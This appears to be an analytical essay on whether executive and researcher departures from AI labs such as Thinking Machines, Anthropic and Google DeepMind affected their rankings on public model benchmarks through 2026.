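Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up full of former OpenAI leaders, should do well if a few people carry a lab's ability with them. Murati founded it with Zoph, Metz and others, and in July 2025 it raised about $2 billion, the largest seed round in Silicon Valley's history. Several of the founders then left. Tulloch went to Meta in late 2025. On 14 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it had hired Zoph, Metz and Schoenholz, and within a day there were reports that two more researchers were leaving. Lilian Weng later returned to OpenAI.

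Pay seems to have been the main reason. A former OpenAI researcher told Kahn and Goldman that people were getting "insane packages" to return. A start-up can offer shares that might be worth billions one day, but larger companies can offer a lot of cash now and shares that employees can sell within months. One $300 million package would have cost Thinking Machines 15% of the money it had raised in that round. The same researcher suggested that Simo also saw a chance to hurt a competitor, since investors dislike founders leaving during fundraising.

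Kahn and Goldman add two less flattering reasons. Nvidia gives priority to its biggest customers, so the new labs may struggle to get chips, and researchers who can't run experiments get bored or worried. The lab had also released only one product, a tool for adapting other people's models, and some staff were frustrated with its direction.

Thinking Machines had no model of its own, and therefore no rank, when the founders left. Its first model, Inkling, came out six months and a day later. The smaller of Inkling's two versions scored higher, at 150.2, which put the lab ninth, 12.3 points behind the record. The company described Inkling as "not the strongest overall model available today", according to The Indian Express' *What is Thinking Machines’ first AI model ‘Inkling’*, and recommended it as a base for customers to adapt.

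A lack of chips explains some of the gap. Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026) reports that the main version of the model has 41 billion active parameters, the ones it uses for any given piece of text, and that the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens (pieces of text, image, audio or video). A common rule of thumb is to multiply these two numbers by six, which gives 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations for pre-training, about a sixth of Epoch's estimate for GPT-5.

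But Epoch estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations, about half as many as Inkling took. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 in January 2026, almost the same as the main version of Inkling in July. Thinking Machines also used Kimi K2.5 to help generate some of its early post-training data. So people who had run much of OpenAI's research used more computing power to match a Chinese lab's model from half a year earlier. They also had to build their training systems from scratch, and some of them left halfway through. Nvidia agreed in March to supply Thinking Machines with a gigawatt of computing capacity, and the staff has grown to about 200, so the next models will be a better test.

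The team-specific capital that Jaravel found among inventors may be part of the explanation, because OpenAI kept most of its team when it lost its top leaders. Inkling is at least hard to reconcile with the idea that a few departing executives take the ability to lead the field with them.

### Anthropic kept its founders

All seven of Anthropic's founders were still in senior posts when the company went public in autumn 2026. The Week's *The new Anthropic multibillionaires* lists Amodei as chief executive, Kaplan as chief science officer, Sam McCandlish as chief architect and Tom Brown as the person in charge of computing power. None of the other four labs has kept its founders this well. Anthropic also had the best public model on Epoch's index from June 2026 until at least the start of September.

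The timing doesn't fit well with the idea that Anthropic overtook OpenAI because its leadership was more stable. In mid-May 2024 Anthropic was 2.3 points behind OpenAI. Over the next two years OpenAI lost most of its leaders and Anthropic lost none of its founders, but Anthropic ended that period 5.8 points behind. It then went ahead within a month. Stable leadership might take several years to help, but we could explain any result this way if we allowed for any delay.

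Success also makes people stay, because people with money and power in a company that is doing well have little reason to leave. Anthropic's seven founders each held shares worth about $20 billion after the company went public, and NDTV's *Anthropic's Seven Billionaires Create A New Kind Of AI Hazard* reports that together they control 50.1% of the votes. xAI's founders, by contrast, had worked for an owner who decided to rebuild their work from scratch.

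NDTV's columnist warns that seven founders who agree with one another may not notice their mistakes. Anthropic's results so far don't support this worry. Although the founders stayed, most of the people around them are new. The investor Paul Kedrosky estimated that the median employee had been at the company for about nine months, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Workforce Growth Puts Employee Tenure and Culture in Focus* (2026). He attributed this to rapid hiring, so it doesn't indicate that people are leaving, but it does mean that Anthropic took the lead with a staff who mostly hadn't worked together for long.

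### Comparing the five labs

The table gives each lab's rank among all developers on Epoch's index, and how many points it was behind the leader.

| Lab and starting date | At the start | 6 months later | 12 months later | 24 months later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Sutskever leaves, May 2024 | 1st | 1st | 1st | 1st |
| xAI: last wave of exits begins, February 2026 | 5th, 9.3 behind | 8th, 8.6 behind | no data yet | no data yet |
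| Meta: hiring campaign, July 2025 | 8th, 14.5 behind | 10th, 22.0 behind | 5th, 9.9 behind | no data yet |
| Thinking Machines Lab: founders leave, January 2026 | no model | 9th, 12.3 behind (a day later) | no data yet | no data yet |
| Anthropic: founders stay, May 2024 | 3rd, 2.3 behind | 2nd, 2.4 behind | 3rd, 5.3 behind | 2nd, 5.8 behind |

A single model release can change these ranks. xAI was eighth on 10 August 2026, six months after Wu's announcement. It rose to fifth two days later, when it released Grok 4.6, and fell to sixth the next day, when Google released a model. xAI's ability to do research presumably did not change much that week, so the ranks are only a rough measure of it.

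With that caution, the table does rule out the pessimists' strongest claim, that losing leaders is always fatal. OpenAI lost its chief scientist and most of its founders and still had the best public model two years later. xAI is arguably a second counterexample, since it lost all but one of its founders and kept improving at the same rate as before.

The table can't rule out a loss of the size economists found. Over two years the frontier rises by about 28 points, so a slowdown of 8% to 15% would lower a lab's score by 2 to 4 points. Epoch's 90% interval for GPT-5.5 Pro is 6 points wide. Nobody could tell from these scores whether OpenAI would have been a few points better if Sutskever, Schulman and Murati had stayed, though it might have been.

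The cases also aren't independent, because much of the evidence concerns one small group of people moving between the same few companies during the same boom. Zoph appears in the table as a loss for OpenAI in 2024 and for Thinking Machines in 2026, when he returned to OpenAI. Tulloch's departure hurt one lab on the list and helped another.

The sample also leaves out labs that stopped competing, which makes leadership losses look easier to survive than they are. Inflection AI, for example, lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft in March 2024 and stopped trying to build the best models. It is not in the table because it has no later scores.

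OpenAI differed from xAI and Thinking Machines mostly in what it had when its leaders left. It was already in first place, with a new base model, an important idea that its rivals had not yet copied, and deputies who understood both. xAI had the chips but was already well behind, and Thinking Machines did not yet have a model. Meta was the only one of the four to climb several places from well behind. It did so under new leaders, and it still had not reached the top of either index by early September 2026.

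## What does Google DeepMind's experience in 2026 show?

Like xAI, Google was already behind when its AI leaders left, but it had huge profits, its own chips and an experienced deputy ready to take over. By the end of October 2026, less than three months after Hassabis gave up daily control, Google had the top score on Artificial Analysis's index. That score is weaker evidence about the effect of the departures if the leaders had done much of the work before they left.

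### From first place to a cancelled model

Gemini 3 Pro led Epoch's index for 23 days from 18 November 2025. Kan and colleagues write that the model forced Altman to declare a "code red" at OpenAI. Google released one more large model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in February 2026, but then released nothing above its smaller Flash class for over seven months. David Silver, the researcher behind the Go-playing program AlphaGo, left after nearly 13 years to found a start-up, Ineffable Intelligence. The Decoder dates his exit to February.

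In April, as Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster, according to The Business Times' *Race to regain AI model supremacy* (2026). That month Google agreed to let the American military use its technology, and Axios reported that several employees had publicly said they resigned over the deal. In May Google announced Gemini 3.5 Pro and promised it for June, but missed that date.

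Shazeer and Jumper announced their departures two days apart in June. Google had earlier paid more than $2 billion to hire Shazeer and part of his team from his start-up, Character.ai, according to Axios. Jumper's departure mattered more to Gemini than his work on AlphaFold suggests. Earlier in the year he had moved to Code Strike, a group Google assembled to improve its models' coding, according to a Financial Times article quoted in the 94040 newsletter post *Google*. Jonas Adler also moved to Code Strike, then followed Jumper to Anthropic.

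Gemini 3.5 Pro never came out. The Business Times reported that Google's own tests showed its new flagship lagging behind rivals in areas such as coding. On 5 August, Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* described the model as months behind, and two days later Kan and colleagues wrote that Google had silently cancelled it. Training such a model can cost as much as $400 million, according to an analyst cited in *Google grapples with employee skepticism about new Gemini model*, a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. That is about 0.2% of the $205 billion that Google plans to spend in 2026, according to The Week's *Google* (2026), so the lost months probably hurt Google more than the lost money.

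Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, took over from Hassabis on 5 August and now reports to Pichai. He had co-led Gemini with Dean, Shazeer and Vinyals, and was the only one of the four left. On 6 August, staff learned at a meeting that some teams would move out of DeepMind and into the main company.

Dean's new company, Discovery Loop, plans to start with machine learning and eventually automate research across science and engineering. It is a public benefit corporation, which commits it to a social purpose as well as to profit. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that weren't purely in its financial interest. Besides investing in the company, Alphabet plans to develop a research framework with it, so Google may still benefit from the group's work. But the four founders had worked together for 14 to 30 years, according to The Decoder. If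 long partnerships matter as much in AI as they did among the inventors Jaravel studied, Google lost a very valuable one.

### Did the departures cause the decline?

The August departures can't have caused Google to miss its June deadline, but earlier ones might have. Kan and colleagues say they had warned clients months before August that Google was losing researchers in reinforcement learning, which labs use to train coding agents. Some people at Google told Axios that low morale partly caused the delay to Gemini 3.5 Pro.

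The delay may also have driven people out. In *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), five current and former employees said colleagues had left because of frustration with Google's place in the race and sinking morale, but also because of large cash offers from Meta and Microsoft and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies went public. A late model could therefore lead people to leave, which could delay the next one.

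Some people had reasons for leaving that were unrelated to model quality, such as the military contract. In 2025 DeepMind also introduced stricter publishing rules, including a six-month embargo on some papers about generative AI, which made the lab less attractive to people who had joined it to do open research. Google denied that the two announcements of 5 August were connected and did not attribute the change of leadership to model delays. The order of events does not show which cause mattered most.

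Losing Hassabis as daily manager may have changed Gemini less than his fame suggests. A former employee quoted in *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026) said that people rarely saw him in the part of the London office where the Gemini team worked. A source told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases. These are only two people's accounts, but they suggest that Google lost more of Gemini's daily direction when Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals left than when Hassabis stepped aside.

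### Who left, and who joined

Nolan also published figures from Zeki Data, a British company that tracks technical staff. Zeki used public information from August 2026 on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering jobs at ten companies. The data exclude managers and executives, so they mostly describe the less famous staff whom FutureSearch considers a lab's durable advantage.

| Company | People joining for each one leaving | Annual growth in research and engineering staff |
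|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | about 2 (third quarter of 2026) | 27% |
| Meta | 3 (2025) | not given |
| OpenAI | 5.7 (2025) | 97% |
| Anthropic | 22 (2025) | 152% |

DeepMind's ratio has fallen steeply from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023. But the table is somewhat unfair to Google, because it compares the quarter of 2026 that included the August departures with full-year figures for 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic also grew from a much smaller base.

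Of those who left DeepMind in the previous twelve months, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. The pessimists' claim that rivals have hired the people Google lost therefore applies more to its ordinary researchers than to the four who left in August.

Zeki also reported a net loss of expertise in language models and multimodal systems, which handle images and sound as well as text. These specialists made up 19.2% of the people who left and 15.6% of those who joined. But if two people joined for each one who left, DeepMind would have gained about 31 such specialists for every 19 it lost, and so ended the year with more of them. Zeki's figures don't measure whether the newcomers were as good.

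In Europe, the Middle East and Africa, DeepMind's share of research and advanced engineering hires fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. Some of that fall was probably unavoidable once American rivals started recruiting there. The same data show DeepMind gaining ground in robotics and in machine learning for science.

### Four views of Google's prospects

Google's leaders argued that the company was too large for a few departures to matter. Hassabis praised the size of its research staff and told Semafor in June that Google won its "fair share of the top talent". Zeki's figures are consistent with a large research staff, but they don't show whether the people who remain can choose the right direction.

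In July, Pichai said Google was at "the frontier level of where the frontier will be when Gemini 4 comes out", according to The Blaze's *Normal people want AI that lies less and protects more* (2026). In other words, he expected Gemini 4 to be about as good as its rivals at release, which outsiders could test.

Kan and colleagues thought Google's main problem was a lack of conviction. Labs that expect AGI soon try to get as much computing power as they can, whereas Google sells chips to its strongest competitor. Meta and SpaceX also rent out computing power, but their terms would let them take it back for their own researchers. According to Kan and colleagues, Google's long-term contracts don't allow this, and its cloud business has beaten the Gemini team in the competition for chips. They forecast that Gemini 4 would not reverse Google's decline and that both Meta and SpaceX's AI business,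 the former xAI, were likely to overtake Google by the end of 2026.

They also offer a financial explanation. They estimate that Gemini was earning $12 billion a year in the second quarter of 2026. By the end of 2027, they expect Google's cloud business to earn over $73 billion a year from other companies' AI and another $120 billion from selling chips. Comparing a 2026 estimate with a forecast for late 2027 exaggerates the difference, but the gap could still lead a chief executive to give customers priority over researchers.

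The chip sales are more a worry for Google's future than an explanation of why it missed its June deadline. Kan and colleagues' estimate of the share going to Anthropic covers shipments from July 2026, after the deadline, although Google was already renting hundreds of thousands of chips to Anthropic. Google has to progress faster than Anthropic to overtake it, and each chip it sells to Anthropic makes that harder by slowing Google's research and speeding up Anthropic's.

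94040, written by a former Google employee who owns the company's shares, argued that the August departures would help Gemini. DeepMind developed as a research laboratory where teams of two or three worked on speculative projects. Researchers won promotion by being the first or last author of a paper, so they had little reason to join a large team. OpenAI abolished the research scientist title and put large groups to work on one system, which suited language models better. After ChatGPT's release, Google directed its best researchers to Gemini, and Dean and Shazeer ended up weighing requests for better Japanese translation against requests for better video analysis. On this view, Google needed engineers who enjoy such work, and the researchers who preferred exploring were bound to leave eventually, as Sutskever left OpenAI and LeCun left Meta.

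This argument is plausible as long as better engineering is enough. It is much weaker when applied to AGI, and the author doesn't claim otherwise. He subtitled the post "LLM Frontier Over AGI Dreams" and interprets Pichai's decision as a refusal to bet the company on AGI, so the post doesn't answer Gwern's worry about a missed idea.

Other reporting partly supports the claim that Google became more focused. Seven people who knew about Gemini's development told Reuters, in a report published by The Business Times, that the reorganisation was part of Google's effort to have the best model again. But DeepMind hasn't narrowed its work much. On 2 December, a Chinese report, 凤凰网科技's *从研究实验室到AI产品工厂，DeepMind正在改变谷歌* (2026), listed DeepMind's recent releases. Besides several Gemini models, they included Genie 4, which generates virtual worlds that users can explore, and tools for voice, video editing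 and programming.

### Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced the first Gemini 4 model, Argon, on 30 September. Shortly before, people with direct access to the project had told Bloomberg that Gemini 4 did well on benchmarks but worse when employees used it, especially for some coding tasks. Two of them thought Google had been "benchmaxxing", or improving a model's test scores at the expense of its usefulness. Google replied that it was inaccurate to say the model was underperforming in areas such as coding, Business Standard reported. Another employee described a "large consensus" inside the company that Gemini 4 was at the frontier.

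In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented the model as one for coding, office work and defence against cyberattacks. Google gave it to selected users first and released it more widely in October. Google reported scores of 99.7% for Argon and 98.7% for GPT-6 Astra on GraphWalks, a test of handling long texts, according to Hindustan Times' *Google takes aim in frontier AI race*. The company also said that employees who used Argon in Antigravity, its coding tool, were submitting over 35% more code written by agents, but nobody outside Google can check this figure.

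Google also cited the Vals Index, a ranking based on work in finance, law, coding and tax. Argon came first with 68.9%, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 67.0% and Astra with 63.1%. An outside ranking is better evidence than Google's own tests, but companies publicise the rankings they win.

Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported more mixed results. Argon scored 53 on Artificial Analysis' main index, level with Astra and 23 points above Gemini 3.1 Pro. That made Google one of the top three labs again, although Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* ranked the model eighth out of 223 in its class, since each lab can have several entries. On Terminal-Bench 4, which tests agents on command-line tasks, Gemini rose from 4% to 57% in one generation but still trailed Claude Sonnet 5.5 (64%), Claude Opus 5.5 (60%) and Astra (59%).

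Argon was also much less likely to make up an answer, with a hallucination rate of 15% on Artificial Analysis's test of factual knowledge, compared with 51% for Astra. This was partly because Argon more often declined to answer. It answered only 50% of the questions correctly, 13 percentage points below Astra and 5 below Gemini 3.1 Pro.

A month later Artificial Analysis changed its index, and Argon looked worse, scoring 50, seven points behind Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). In the new version, 60% of the score comes from tests with private questions or answers, which are harder for a lab to train for, so a worse result is what we would expect if Google had tuned Argon for public benchmarks. But the mix of subjects also changed, and a new coding test counts for 15% of the total, so Argon may instead have been weaker at the new subjects.

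Some experienced users had similar doubts. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the model a substantial advance for Google but was not tempted to use it instead of the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Pichai's forecast held up fairly well. Argon was close to the frontier when it came out, though not clearly in the lead.

### Why Argon is a poor test of the August departures

Google announced Argon 56 days after Dean and Vinyals left. The model's training data ends in March 2026, according to thezvi's summary of Google's documentation, and Gemini 4 was already in training at the time of the August announcements. Pre-training a model this large takes months, so the people who left must have been at Google when it made most of the important decisions about the model's size, design and data. Argon is partly their achievement, as OpenAI's first reasoning models were partly Sutskever's.

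Argon shows that the remaining staff could finish a large model without those who left. It improved most on agentic tasks, which counts against the idea that losing reinforcement learning researchers had left Google unable to build good agents.

Kan and colleagues had also treated the August departures as evidence about Gemini 4, writing that these were obviously "not the actions of people excited about Gemini 4 Pro". The 2024 exits from OpenAI had prompted similar guesses. Both labs had strong models on the way, so outsiders should be careful about judging an unreleased model by departures before its release.

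### Google takes the lead, then loses it

On 28 October Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the new version of the index, with 59 points against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for Astra. It led on four of the nine tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), but not in coding or knowledge work. Only selected users could try it at first, starting with people who defend computer systems, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026), which called the model a comeback.

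| Google model | Date of score | Artificial Analysis index | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 30 September | 53 (old version) | level with GPT-6 Astra |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 27 October | 50 (new version) | 6th |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 28 October | 59 (new version) | 1st |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 18 November | 61 | 3rd, according to Google |

Kan and colleagues forecast that Google had basically no chance of having the best model again. Within twelve weeks the forecast had proved wrong, at least on this index, where Carbon led by one point. Their forecast about Meta also looked doubtful by then, since Carbon was nine points ahead of Meta's best model, although Meta's and SpaceX's models both beat Carbon at knowledge work.

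Google's lead lasted a few weeks at most. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 in November and passed Carbon, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. A year earlier, Gemini 3 Pro had held first place on Epoch's index for about as long. Google therefore reached first place both with and without its old leaders, but didn't hold it for long either time.

Google announced Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November as a cheaper model that only larger, slower models could beat, according to OKdiario's *La nueva IA de Google recrea en 3D el despacho* (2026). Google also said the model ranked first on Artificial Analysis's index of coding agents, with 58.6 points, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *«غوغل» تطرح «جيميناي 4 نيون» لتعزيز البرمجة وتحليل البيانات بتكلفة أقل*. Claude Opus 5.5 had scored 62 on that index in October, so Artificial Analysis had probably revised the index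 since then, and the two scores may not be comparable.

In the last week of November, Google held the top three places on Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. But the margins were small: Carbon had 1,527 points and Claude Opus 5.5, in fifth place, had 1,507. Under the standard formula for such ratings, people would prefer Carbon's answer about 53% of the time. In front-end coding (building the visible part of websites and apps), Claude Fable 5.2 led Carbon by 53 points and would win about 58% of the votes, based on figures in IT之家's *AI 大模型周榜* (2026). Front-end design was one of the weaknesses that Google employees had described to Bloomberg in September.

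### Which models would be a better test?

Carbon and Neon are better evidence than Argon about the new leadership, because Google had more time to work on them after August. Carbon scored nine points higher than Argon at the same standard price per token. This is consistent with a second round of post-training on the same base model, though the price is only weak evidence of that. If so, the new leaders have shown that they can get better results from a base model they inherited, but not that they can plan a good one.

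Even if the departures had slowed Google, the effect would be almost impossible to detect so far. An 8% cut in its pace from 5 August would have put the lab about ten days behind its old path by the beginning of December, and a 15% cut would have put it about eighteen days behind. A single release date can move by more than that for ordinary reasons.

The better test is the first base model that Google planned after August. Even if Google had begun training it on the day the leaders left, a hundred days of pre-training would have ended in mid-November, and post-training would take months more, so it is unlikely to come out before 2027. Another test is whether Google has the next big idea first or, if another lab does, how Google responds, because the pessimists think it has lost the skill of choosing such ideas early.

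By then, however, Anthropic will have received many more of Google's chips. If Google's 2027 models are disappointing, the company may have lost its research judgement or sold too much of its computing power. Estimates of training compute could help distinguish these explanations. A weak model trained with as much computing power as its rivals used would suggest poor judgement, while one trained with much less would suggest that the chip sales were to blame.
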